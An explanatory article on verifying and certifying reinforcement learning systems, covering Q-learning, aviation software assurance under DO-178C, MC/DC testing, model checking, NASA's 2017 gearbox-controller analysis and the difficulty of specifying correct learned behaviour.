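# Verifying reinforcement learning systems and certifying learned behaviour

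## Reinforcement learning and how ordinary software is verified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in which situation. The designer supplies a reward, a number that arrives after each action, instead of writing rules of behaviour, and the learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to robots, board games, driving and medical treatment plans. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Aircraft software has undergone a strict form of verification since the early 1980s, which makes that practice the natural standard for judging learned programs proposed for uses where a failure could kill people.

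### States, actions and rewards

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the usual framing. The learner, or agent, works in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and the next state. Everything the agent cannot change at will counts as the environment, so a robot's motors are usually part of the environment. Control engineers use the same framing but call the agent a controller and the environment a plant (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

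One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, which is either high or low. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on low charge it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search that begins on high charge never empties the battery, though it may leave the charge low. A search that begins on low charge may empty it, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

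Mathematically this is a Markov decision process. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, write such a process as a tuple ⟨T, S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- T is the set of time steps at which the agent acts.
- S is the state space, the set of all situations the system can be in, as described to the learner.
- A is the set of actions.
- P is the environment model. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
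- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the average reward that follows action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on the world. For example, if an old battery drains faster than a new one, a state that omits the battery's age does not meet the requirement.

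A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. In general it gives each action a probability, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected discounted return as large as possible, where the return from time t is

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. The designer expresses the goal through the rewards, and Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps towards it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game.

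### One step of Q-learning

Many algorithms reach a policy by first estimating how good each action is. The quantity Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q values of the best possible policy would only have to take the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning, one of the oldest such algorithms, starts from guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

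Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The new estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the bracket is the difference between this and the old estimate.

In an example with invented numbers, the can-collecting robot on low charge values searching at 2.0, recharging at 1.8 and waiting at 1.5, and on high charge its best action is worth 4.0. The learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot searches on low charge, the battery dies, the reward is −3 and the next state is high. The fresh estimate is −3 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 0.6, the gap is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4, and the new value of searching is 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 1.86. Searching still ranks first,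 so the robot's preferred action stays the same. If the battery dies again on the next such search, the value drops to 1.86 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 1.86) ≈ 1.73. That is below 1.8, so the robot now prefers to recharge, an abrupt change in behaviour caused by a gradual change in the estimate.

The robot can learn what recharging is worth only if it sometimes recharges. It therefore has to balance exploitation, taking the best action known so far, with exploration, deliberately taking one that looks worse in case it turns out better. A common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, which takes the best known action with probability 1 − ε and one at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the robot takes the best known action about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA technical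 memorandum, uses as its worked example a gearbox controller that also learns this way.

### Where the learning is kept, and when it stops

The robot's five Q values, two for high charge and three for low, fit in a table, but larger problems have too many states for one. Landers and Doryab put the number of states in computer Go at about 10^170, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe, and most robots have states that vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights. A deep Q-network takes the state as a list of numbers and returns an estimated Q value for every action at once. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the square of the bracketed gap above. Other methods skip the Q values and adjust a network that is itself the policy.

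The network generalises, so it produces an output even for states the agent has never visited. An update to its weights can also shift the estimates for many states at once, whereas an update to a table changes only one entry.

Q-learning is called model-free because it learns only from the steps the agent has taken, without using the environment model P. Model-based methods do use an environment model, which the designer may supply or the agent may build as it goes. If the model is known and the tables are small, a computer can find the best policy by dynamic programming, without trial and error.

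A frozen policy no longer changes after deployment, while an online learner keeps changing its policy in use. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe a mix of the two, where training during development gives the system a good start and later learning adapts it to the environment it operates in. They call training during development "offline", but "offline reinforcement learning" has since come to mean learning from a fixed set of recorded data, so "frozen" is the safer word for a policy that has stopped changing.

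### How civil aviation assures its software

Conventional methods have helped make commercial flight very safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets as 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. In the slides *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center, who co-wrote the 2017 memorandum, also credits simple designs, mechanical backups and well-trained pilots.

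In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design. Goodloe counts more than 1,500 safety criteria that the maker of a large passenger aircraft must meet. For the software, most makers follow DO-178C, a guideline that the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives and describes activities that can satisfy them and the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, so a company may make its own argument for safety if it can persuade the FAA.

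The work begins with requirements and a hazard analysis. Engineers identify how each of the aircraft's functions could fail and classify each failure by its consequences as minor (D), major (C), hazardous (B) or catastrophic (A). The class determines the software's level, and higher levels have more objectives to satisfy.

An invented example is an engine warning light at level A that must come on whenever the oil is too hot or the oil pressure is too low. Engineers refine this requirement into exact limits, such as 120 degrees and 30 units of pressure, and then into a line of code that switches the light on if temperature > 120 or pressure < 30. At every refinement they must show traceability, a documented link from the code back to the requirement and the hazard analysis, and from each requirement to the tests that exercise it. Code that doesn't trace back to a requirement is a concern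 because it may do something nobody asked for.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe gives the logical form of a functional specification, where ψ describes the starting conditions and φ the required result. A system is functionally correct if, whenever it runs from a state where ψ holds, it finishes in a state where φ holds. Goodloe calls a specification this exact "actionable", and it also defines what counts as unwanted behaviour. For the warning light, ψ is that both sensors deliver valid readings, and φ is that the light is on exactly when one of the two limits is broken. Safety-critical programs also tend to follow coding rules that exclude recursion (procedures that call themselves) and claiming new memory while running, so that engineers can bound the time and memory the programs will need.

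People often confuse verification, validation and certification, and this light shows how they differ. Verification shows that the code does what the specification demands, which is to turn the light on when the oil is hot or its pressure is low, and keep it off otherwise. Validation shows that the specification is right for the intended use. Suppose oil pressure is always low for a few seconds while an engine starts. The light then comes on at every start, as specified, and pilots get used to ignoring it. The code has passed verification, but the specification has failed validation. Certification is the regulator's acceptance that the evidence is enough for a stated use, here this light in this type of aircraft. If the maker later wants to use the same code in a helicopter with a different engine, most of the verification may still apply, but someone has to validate the specification again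 and the regulator has to make a new decision.

### Testing, and how much testing is enough

Testers working under DO-178C derive their tests from the requirements rather than the code, because someone who writes tests from the code will tend to assume its output is correct and won't notice a requirement the programmer left out. But requirements-based tests can leave parts of the code unexercised, so engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests have exercised.

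Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) rank the measures by strictness in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. They wrote for DO-178B, the previous edition, whose software levels match those of DO-178C. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as the "or" in the warning light, to come out both true and false. Level A software must meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires each condition inside a decision to take both values and the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

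A stands for "oil too hot" and B for "pressure too low". The correct code computes "A or B". The last three columns show what three incorrect versions would compute.

| Test | A | B | A or B (right) | A only | A and B | A or B, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | on | on | off | on |
| 2 | false | true | on | off | off | on |
| 3 | false | false | off | off | off | off |
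| 4 | true | true | on | on | on | off |

Tests 1 and 3 achieve decision coverage because the light goes on in one and stays off in the other, but a program that ignored oil pressure would pass both. Tests 3 and 4 achieve decision coverage and also give each condition both values, but the program that ignores pressure would still pass, as would one with "and" in place of "or". MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Only A changes between tests 1 and 3, only B changes between tests 2 and 3, and the light changes in both cases. Both faulty programs fail at least one of these three tests.

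They do not expose the program in the last column, which switches the light off when both faults occur together. Only test 4 does. Running all four tests is practical for two conditions, but the number of combinations doubles with every condition added. A decision with n independent conditions has 2^n combinations, while MC/DC can be achieved with n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne units from 1995. About four fifths of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the nearly 69 billion combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs 37 tests.

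A program can contain errors even if its tests fully satisfy MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether x is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy the criterion, but both would still pass if the programmer had typed 500 by mistake. They advise adding tests just below the limit, just above it and exactly on it. Choosing these tests requires judgement about where mistakes are likely, and a coverage percentage does not show that.

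### What proof and model checking add

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quoted by van Wesel and Goodloe, said that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". For example, a program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

A formal proof can cover every possible input because it reasons about the program text, with symbols in place of particular inputs. Suppose a routine outputs 20 if a control command x is greater than 20, and otherwise outputs x. The claim is that the output never exceeds 20. If x > 20, the output is 20. Otherwise x is at most 20, and so is the output. These two cases cover every possible x. Proofs about real programs need thousands of such steps, which tools such as Frama-C and SPARK-Ada generate from code that engineers have annotated with its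 specification. Automatic provers then handle the steps they can, or a person works through them with an interactive prover.

Model checking is more mechanical. The engineer describes the system as a state machine, which is a set of states and the possible moves between them, and specifies a property such as "the system never enters this bad state". The checker then explores the states the machine can reach, and either confirms that the property holds in all of them or returns a counterexample, a specific path that ends in a violation.

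The model of the can-collecting robot is small enough to check by hand. To its high and low charge states, we can add a third, "flat", for a dead battery. Under the policy "search on high charge, recharge on low", searching from high leads to high or low, and recharging leads from low back to high. No path reaches flat, so the battery never goes flat in a run of any length. Under the policy "always search", the checker would return the path high, low, flat. A probabilistic model checker can also use the transition probabilities to calculate how likely the robot is to reach the flat state.

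Model checking is common in industry, though van Wesel and Goodloe note that it handles partial specifications, such as the unreachability of bad states, and not everything a program should do. The FAA's circular recognises DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, and Goodloe reports that companies increasingly use formal tools to earn credit towards certification.

Both techniques depend on how well the program or model matches the real system. Testing on real hardware partly avoids this dependence. The proof about the control command holds for the program as written, and the result about the robot holds for the state machine as drawn. If a worn battery can go flat during a search that began on high charge, the state machine is wrong, and the robot can stop in the corridor even though the proof about the state machine is still valid.

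## Why learned policies are harder to verify: NASA's 2017 analysis

Perry van Wesel, of Eindhoven University of Technology, and Alwyn Goodloe published their analysis in June 2017 as a technical memorandum, a format NASA uses for preliminary findings. They distinguish two ways to make a learning system safe. Engineers can write rules of safe operation, such as "stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front", and build a run-time monitor, a separate program that watches the system in use and reports or blocks violations. Where nobody can write such rules, engineers have to verify the learner itself.

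Van Wesel and Goodloe give four reasons why a learner is hard to verify. Conventional methods assume that the program doesn't change. A learner's properties depend on its data as well as its code. The result rests on several layers of assumptions, and a false one can undermine those above it. Finally, safe behaviour should be predictable, but learning requires exploration. Van Wesel and Goodloe offer no general solution. Each reason applies only in some cases, and freezing the policy removes part of the difficulty.

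### A program that changes

Testing, proof and model checking all give results about one program. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a new program, so a result about the current program may not hold for the next one the learner returns.

The can-collecting robot shows how quickly this can happen. Its second failed search on low charge was enough to switch its low-charge policy from searching to recharging. A model checker run before that search would find a path to a flat battery, while one run afterwards would prove that, exploration aside, the battery never goes flat. A few lucky searches could reverse the result again.

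Whether the robot's battery can go flat depends on the five numbers in its Q-learning table, which change with the robot's experience after deployment. The code itself stays fixed, as it does in ordinary programs that store changing numbers. But an engineer can't prove that the battery never goes flat whatever the table contains, because some tables make the robot search on low charge.

Van Wesel and Goodloe acknowledge that freezing the policy removes this problem, so conventional methods then apply. They cite a case from 2002 in which engineers at Goodrich and Barron Associates verified a neural network that the companies had proposed as a replacement for the large lookup tables in aircraft fuel gauges.

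Learned policies and ordinary programs can both have too many possible inputs to test, so the number of inputs doesn't separate them either. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers, for which trying every input would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of a mechanism's correctness has to use its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box.

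Engineers can check a multiplier one part at a time because its designers gave each part a known job. A trained network has structure that verifiers can use too, but nobody assigned jobs to its weights. A policy also makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the next input. Landers and Doryab note that checking t consecutive decisions by a network of n nodes is about as hard as checking one decision by a network of t × n nodes. In the worst case, the work grows from 2^n to 2^(t·n).

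### Properties that come from data

A noisy sensor reading spoils the output an ordinary program computes from it, but van Wesel and Goodloe point out that the same reading in training data can affect everything the learner does afterwards. An engineer therefore can't tell from the learning algorithm's code whether the resulting policy is safe, and a high score in training doesn't show that it is.

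Amir, Corsi and colleagues tested this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) on a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy is a neural network that receives seven distance readings plus the distance and direction of the target, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. They used three learning algorithms with 52 random seeds each (a seed fixes the random numbers used in training), and kept five versions from each seed after different amounts of training, for a total of 780 policies. All had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

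A verifier then searched for sensor readings at which a policy would drive into an obstacle although it could have turned away. It found such readings for 752 of the 780 policies. Three other properties concerned turning on the spot forever, and only two policies satisfied all six properties. The researchers confirmed on a physical robot that policies that failed the checks misbehaved. More training didn't always help, since in 32 cases a policy satisfied one of the turning properties but a later version from the same seed violated it.

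These counterexamples show that failures are possible, but not how often the robot would encounter them. The training scores suggest that many of the situations were rare. The experiment also limits the implications of van Wesel and Goodloe's point about data, because the verifier found the faults by examining the finished networks, without using the training data. The training run explains why a policy has a property, but a proof about a frozen policy doesn't have to refer to the training run.

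A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so when someone retrains it, a small random difference early in training leads to different experience and then to a different policy. The 2026 robotics paper *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* contains a good example.

In that paper's peg-insertion task, some random seeds produced policies that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on the real robot, where the timing was less exact. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions and kept the one that performed best with the noise.

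Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such differences make safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement after a change may be due to chance. Their method reduces the differences by making a policy more random wherever its value estimates are uncertain. Suppose one run values two actions at 2.0 and 1.9, and another run values them at 1.9 and 2.0. If each policy takes its best action, the two always disagree. If each instead picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), with the "temperature" α set to 1, one policy picks the first action 52% of the time and the other 48%, so they behave almost alike. The method lowers the temperature as the estimates settle. On 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude, with a modest increase in training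 time. However, consistent policies can still share a fault, and evidence about one set of weights still applies only to that set.

### Four layers of assumptions

A learner has to handle situations that were not in its training data, and the data alone can't tell it how. Van Wesel and Goodloe cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which a learner without any outside assumptions does no better than random guessing. They sort the assumptions behind a learning system into four kinds:

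- Environment assumptions concern the surroundings, for example how steep the roads are.
- Platform assumptions concern the system's other components: whether they fail, and how accurate they are.
- Data assumptions concern the training examples. Common ones are that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as later inputs, that similar inputs have similar outputs, and that nobody has tampered with them.
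- Algorithm assumptions concern the learning method: that the task can be learned from data, that the reward leads to good behaviour, and that training doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution.

Each kind of assumption can depend on those listed before it. Suppose a speed sensor is accurate to within 5% only above freezing, and the car trains in colder weather. The environment assumption is then false, so the sensor is less accurate than assumed, the training data contain wrong speeds, and the algorithm converges to the wrong values.

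Ordinary software also depends on the first two kinds of assumption. The specification of the engine warning light, for instance, assumed valid sensor readings. Learning adds the data and algorithm layers. One false assumption does not invalidate every result. A proof that a frozen policy never selects a downshift in first gear depends on the gear reading but not on the slope of the road. A prediction of engine speed after the shift depends on much more. It therefore makes sense to record which assumptions each verified property uses.

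Van Wesel and Goodloe say that the assumption of independent, identically distributed examples is always false to some degree. In reinforcement learning it fails by construction, because each state depends on the one before. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy also shapes the distribution of states it encounters, so changing the policy changes its inputs.

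### Exploration against predictability

A learner needs to explore, but exploration makes its behaviour hard to predict. Van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that restricting exploration makes a system safer but may severely limit what it learns.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove an extreme version of this conflict. They consider an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour eventually in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because in some of these environments the best course of action is one it has neglected. Suppose that opportunities for a fatal mistake keep recurring, and that each one the agent explores has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its probability of surviving a thousand such trials is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and this probability tends to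 zero as the trials continue.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". They assume that no course of action secures almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

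This result concerns the limit of infinite time, for an agent that can't rule out any computable environment. The designer of a gearbox can rule out nearly all of them. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other, and so recover from any mistake. This assumption holds in a simulator that restarts after a crash, but not on a road. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

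A frozen policy stops exploring before deployment, so the conflict arises only during training. An online learner can still explore while a monitor blocks actions that a rule forbids. The monitor doesn't help with harms that no rule covers, or with actions whose consequences nobody can predict.

### What can be checked, and when

Van Wesel and Goodloe list what engineers can verify before deployment and what they have to leave until the system runs.

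| What is checked | Before deployment | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| The action chosen in each state | Possible for a frozen policy without random choices | Recheck the states that an update has changed |
| Sequences of actions | Needs an environment model | Compare the observed actions with the rule |
| Properties of the learning algorithm | Mathematical proof, valid for any data | Rough estimates, for example from recent rewards |
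| Assumptions about the data | Ranges are easy to check, independence is hard | Check single inputs; estimate the rest |
| Assumptions about environment and platform | State them explicitly | Measure them where a sensor can |
| Whether an input resembles the training data | Not applicable | Look for anomalies; unsuitable for online learners |

The first two rows differ in what they require. "Never take this action in any of these states" is a single-decision property, which applies to the action chosen in each state regardless of what follows. It can be checked from the policy alone. A closed-loop property applies to the whole sequence of states that the policy and environment produce together. Without an environment model, any action might lead to any state, so a checker can't rule out any sequence.

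For online learners, van Wesel and Goodloe suggest an argument by induction. If the policy satisfies the specification at the start, and a checker approves every change, then the policy still satisfies it after any number of changes. When the policy is a table, the checker has to look at only one state after each step, but when it is a neural network, the checker may have to verify the whole policy again after every update.

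### The gearbox

NASA's 2017 analysis uses the controller of a five-gear automatic gearbox as its worked example. The controller's state consists of the car's speed in whole metres per second, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute (RPM), and the gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. It uses Q-learning with the ε-greedy rule and receives a large reward for reaching 30 m/s, which is divided by the time taken. Smaller rewards for speed guide it during training. It receives large penalties for failing to reach 30 m/s within 40 seconds and for actions that would break the gearbox.

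Van Wesel and Goodloe set eight requirements:

- R1: it does not shift down in first gear.
- R2: it does not shift up in fifth gear.
- R3: it does not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM.
- R4: it does not cause the engine to fall below 1,000 RPM, except in first gear.
- R5: it does not shift twice in immediate succession.
- R6: it does not shift too quickly.
- R7: the learning converges.
- R8: the rate of convergence has a bound.

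NASA's 2017 analysis also lists ten assumptions, including that slopes are no steeper than 20%, that the car moves forward, that sensor readings are within 5% of the true value, and that similar inputs have similar outputs. An accelerometer can check the slope, and a speed sensor can check the direction. The assumption about similar inputs is harder to interpret. Two neighbouring states will need different actions, because the right action has to change somewhere between low and high engine speed. At best, the assumption can apply to quantities such as the Q values, not to the choice of gear.

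#### R1 and R2: forbidden actions

With 31 speeds (0 to 30 m/s), 11 engine speeds (1,000 to 6,000 RPM) and 5 gears, there are 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states. Each state has three actions, so there are 5,115 Q values. First gear accounts for 341 of the states. To check R1 for a frozen policy, a program compares the three Q values in each of these states and confirms that shifting down never ranks first. Checking R2 takes another 341 comparisons. The checks cover every relevant state and take a computer a fraction of a second.

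This check may be stricter than necessary. Once a gear is engaged, engine speed and road speed rise together, so a car never travels at 30 m/s in first gear with the engine at 1,000 RPM. The learner never visits that state, so the three values for that state remain at their initial guesses. The program might report a violation there that could never occur on the road.

The check isn't enough for an online learner, because the ε-greedy rule sometimes picks an action at random instead of by ranking. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the controller shifts down at random in one out of 30 decisions on average. At ten decisions a second, that is about once every three seconds in first gear. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that a monitor intercept the illegal action and force the controller to choose another. This enforces R1 whatever the policy has learned, and the controller can still explore freely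 among the legal actions. However, the monitor becomes closely tied to the system it watches.

#### R3 and R4: limits on engine speed

Whether a shift over-revs the engine depends on what happens after it, so checking these requirements takes a model of the environment. Suppose that shifting from third gear to second multiplies the engine speed by 10/7. The shift is then safe up to 4,200 RPM. But the controller receives engine speed only in steps of 500 RPM, and the level from 4,000 to 4,499 includes both safe and unsafe speeds, so the same action in the same state breaks R3 only some of the time.

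Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore replace the ban with a requirement that the probability of the gearbox causing the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM be at most 10^-5. If no model of the environment exists, they propose learning one during training, which assumes that the training conditions are representative of later use. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents a method of this kind that combines a trained policy, a Markov decision process and a requirement written in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how likely a sequence of events is. The method also works for policies that choose their actions at random.

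Van Wesel and Goodloe don't say whether the figure of 10^-5 is per shift, per trip or per some other unit. A car that makes 200 shifts on each of 1,000 trips makes 200,000 shifts. Over those trips, a limit of 10^-5 per shift would allow an average of two over-revs, while the same limit per trip would allow an average of 0.01.

An engineer who knows the gear ratio could avoid using probabilities for this shift. With a sensor error of up to 5%, the shift is safe at any reading up to 3,990 RPM, which is 95% of 4,200. On the controller's scale, the engineer would have to forbid the shift at the level that begins at 3,500 RPM and at every higher level. This turns part of R3 into a single-decision property that a program can check by enumeration, but it also forbids some harmless shifts.

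#### R5 and R6: forbidden sequences

"Too quickly" has no exact meaning without a number, so Van Wesel and Goodloe introduce η, the minimum number of decisions to stay in gear between two shifts. R6 then forbids two shifts separated by fewer than η decisions to stay. R5 forbids two shifts in a row (up–up, down–down, up–down and down–up), so R6 already includes R5 whenever η is at least 1.

A monitor can enforce the rule by counting decisions since the last shift. The controller can't reliably learn the rule, because its state contains no record of when it last shifted, and the rewards don't account for quick shifting. Adding the counter to the state would solve the first problem. With η = 3, the counter takes four values, from 0 to 3, and the state space grows to 6,820 states. R6 then becomes a ban on shifting in every state where the counter is below 3, which can again be checked by enumerating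 states.

The rules can also conflict. If the engine approaches 6,000 RPM just after a shift, R3 may require another shift while R6 forbids it. A monitor that only blocks actions would prevent one violation and allow the other, so the designer has to decide which rule takes precedence.

#### R7 and R8: convergence

These two requirements concern the learning algorithm. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose proving them mathematically before deployment, but warn that such guarantees may not hold in practice. A proof that learning will eventually succeed doesn't show whether it has succeeded yet. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, designed monitors to check this. They remark that the 2017 approach doesn't use the algorithm's inner structure.

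One of the monitors records the agent's steps, builds an environment model from them, and calculates the remaining uncertainty in each state's estimated value. In an invented police-patrol scheduling example with 18 states, learning counts as sufficient once the estimated bias is below 5% and the standard deviation below 2% of the value in every state. The calculation works only if the agent has tried every action in every state at least once. For the gearbox, that would include the downshifts that R1 forbids and the states that can't occur, so an engineer would have to remove these first.

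### What has dated since 2017

Van Wesel and Goodloe called reinforcement learning the most transparent and best understood kind of machine learning, and wrote that it commonly learns online. Both descriptions fit the gearbox, whose whole policy is a table that anyone can inspect. They fit current practice less well, because the policies Marzari and colleagues describe are typically deep neural networks, and the work they survey mostly verifies them after training and before deployment. Freezing the policy removes the problem of a changing program, but a checker can't list the states one by one when the network's inputs are continuous, so it has to reason about whole regions of states at once.

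Tools for verifying neural networks have improved a great deal since 2017. That year, van Wesel and Goodloe cited a very recent method by Guy Katz and colleagues for proving limits on the outputs of deep networks, but judged formal verification of learning systems impractical or impossible in most cases. By 2026, Marzari and colleagues could compare more than a dozen methods. The 2017 judgement is now too pessimistic for single decisions by small frozen networks. Amir and colleagues usually got an answer about one decision within seconds for networks with two hidden layers of 16 nodes.

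In their results, verification also took longer as the number of decisions grew. Queries about two consecutive decisions usually took minutes, and queries about twelve usually took hours. Almost a tenth of all queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, and all of these involved twelve decisions. Van Wesel and Goodloe's distinction between actions and sequences of actions therefore still matters. Marzari and colleagues divide the field in the same way, and find that methods for single decisions are the most mature, while methods for longer runs still lack standard benchmarks.

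## Specifying what correct behaviour is

Each check on NASA's gearbox controller compared its behaviour with a written requirement, such as "do not shift down in first gear". For many of the tasks that engineers give to learning systems, nobody has managed to write such a requirement. Goodloe argued in 2022 that this is the main obstacle to assuring learned systems, ahead of the difficulty of scaling up verification tools.

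### Goodloe's argument

The argument starts from the actionable specifications of conventional assurance, with their starting condition ψ and required result φ. For a neural network that computes an output y = f(x), the corresponding claim is

for every x in D: if y = f(x), then φ(x, y)

where D is a set of inputs and φ is the required relation between input and output. For the gearbox rule above, D contains every state in first gear, and φ(x, y) means that y is not "shift down".

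Goodloe observes that promoters of machine learning often recommend it for systems that nobody knows how to specify. Developers then supply examples instead of requirements, and those examples are the only description of the task. In a set of slides, Goodloe distinguishes this use from cases where conventional methods work but a learned component is cheaper or performs better. In those cases, engineers can derive a specification from what the conventional system has to do.

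Testing, proof and monitoring are all difficult without a specification. A tester needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. Developers usually hold back part of their examples for testing, but this supports at best a statistical claim about inputs that resemble the examples. A prover needs a formal property, φ, to prove. A run-time monitor needs a rule to check, so it can detect that a learned autopilot has left a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map), but not that a classifier has mistaken another animal for a Persian cat.

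Goodloe observes that many research groups verify the same few properties because so few actionable specifications are known. The most popular is adversarial robustness. A classifier N is robust at an input x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within a distance δ of x₀, so small disturbances don't change the label. Tools can check this automatically, but it is a poor substitute for correctness, since a network that labels every picture "hummingbird" is perfectly robust. A policy shouldn't be robust everywhere, because neighbouring states sometimes need different actions.

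Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate give a similar diagnosis for reinforcement learning in *Towards verifiable and safe model-free reinforcement learning*. They argue that a main reason it has had so little success in safety-critical uses is the lack of formal ways to specify requirements, and they set out to develop them. Goodloe's response is instead to concentrate on systems that already have an actionable specification, and not to give up that requirement for the sake of speed.

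### Birds, erratic driving and collision avoidance

How well the argument holds depends on the task. One of Goodloe's examples is a classifier that learns from many gigabytes of bird pictures. Nobody can define a hummingbird in terms of pixel values, but a birdwatcher can tell whether the classifier got a picture right, so testers can check its answers one picture at a time. A proof would need a condition that also covers the pictures nobody has looked at, and there isn't one. A monitor would need a second judge of every picture while the system is running. The argument is therefore stronger against proof and monitoring than against testing.

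Human drivers understand the rule "do not behave erratically", which engineers might formalise as "make at most two lane changes in 30 seconds". Goodloe describes an autonomous car that suddenly makes several lane changes and then leaves the highway. The car would break the engineers' rule, although it may have been responding sensibly to a pothole and then to news of an accident ahead. The same rule would allow a car to brake hard for no reason. The engineers can add clauses about braking and swerving within a lane, but they cannot tell when the list is complete.

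Correct behaviour is easier to specify for collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, warns of possible collisions and recommends horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so Goodloe reasons that they can write exact conditions for tests and monitors. Researchers have since proved some conditions of this kind for neural networks.

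Reinforcement learning has tasks of both sorts, depending largely on what the state contains. An engineer can write rules about a state that lists physical quantities such as speed and distance, but a policy whose state is a camera image has the same problem as the bird classifier.

An objection to this argument is that regulators license human pilots, although nobody has an actionable specification of a good pilot. Some people have proposed licensing learned components in the same way, which Goodloe considers reasonable but premature. Besides passing an examination, candidates for a licence must often reach a minimum age and complete an apprenticeship that can last years, during which those who cope badly with chaotic situations drop out. Researchers don't yet understand the role of maturity and mentoring well enough to find an equivalent for a machine.

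### When partial rules are enough

Safety may not need a full specification of correct behaviour. A safety property is usually described as requiring only that "something bad does not happen", so an engineer who can't define good driving can still forbid leaving the road. Goodloe accepts a version of this argument. Even if nobody can specify the learned component itself, engineers may be able to specify safe operation in terms of the components around it.

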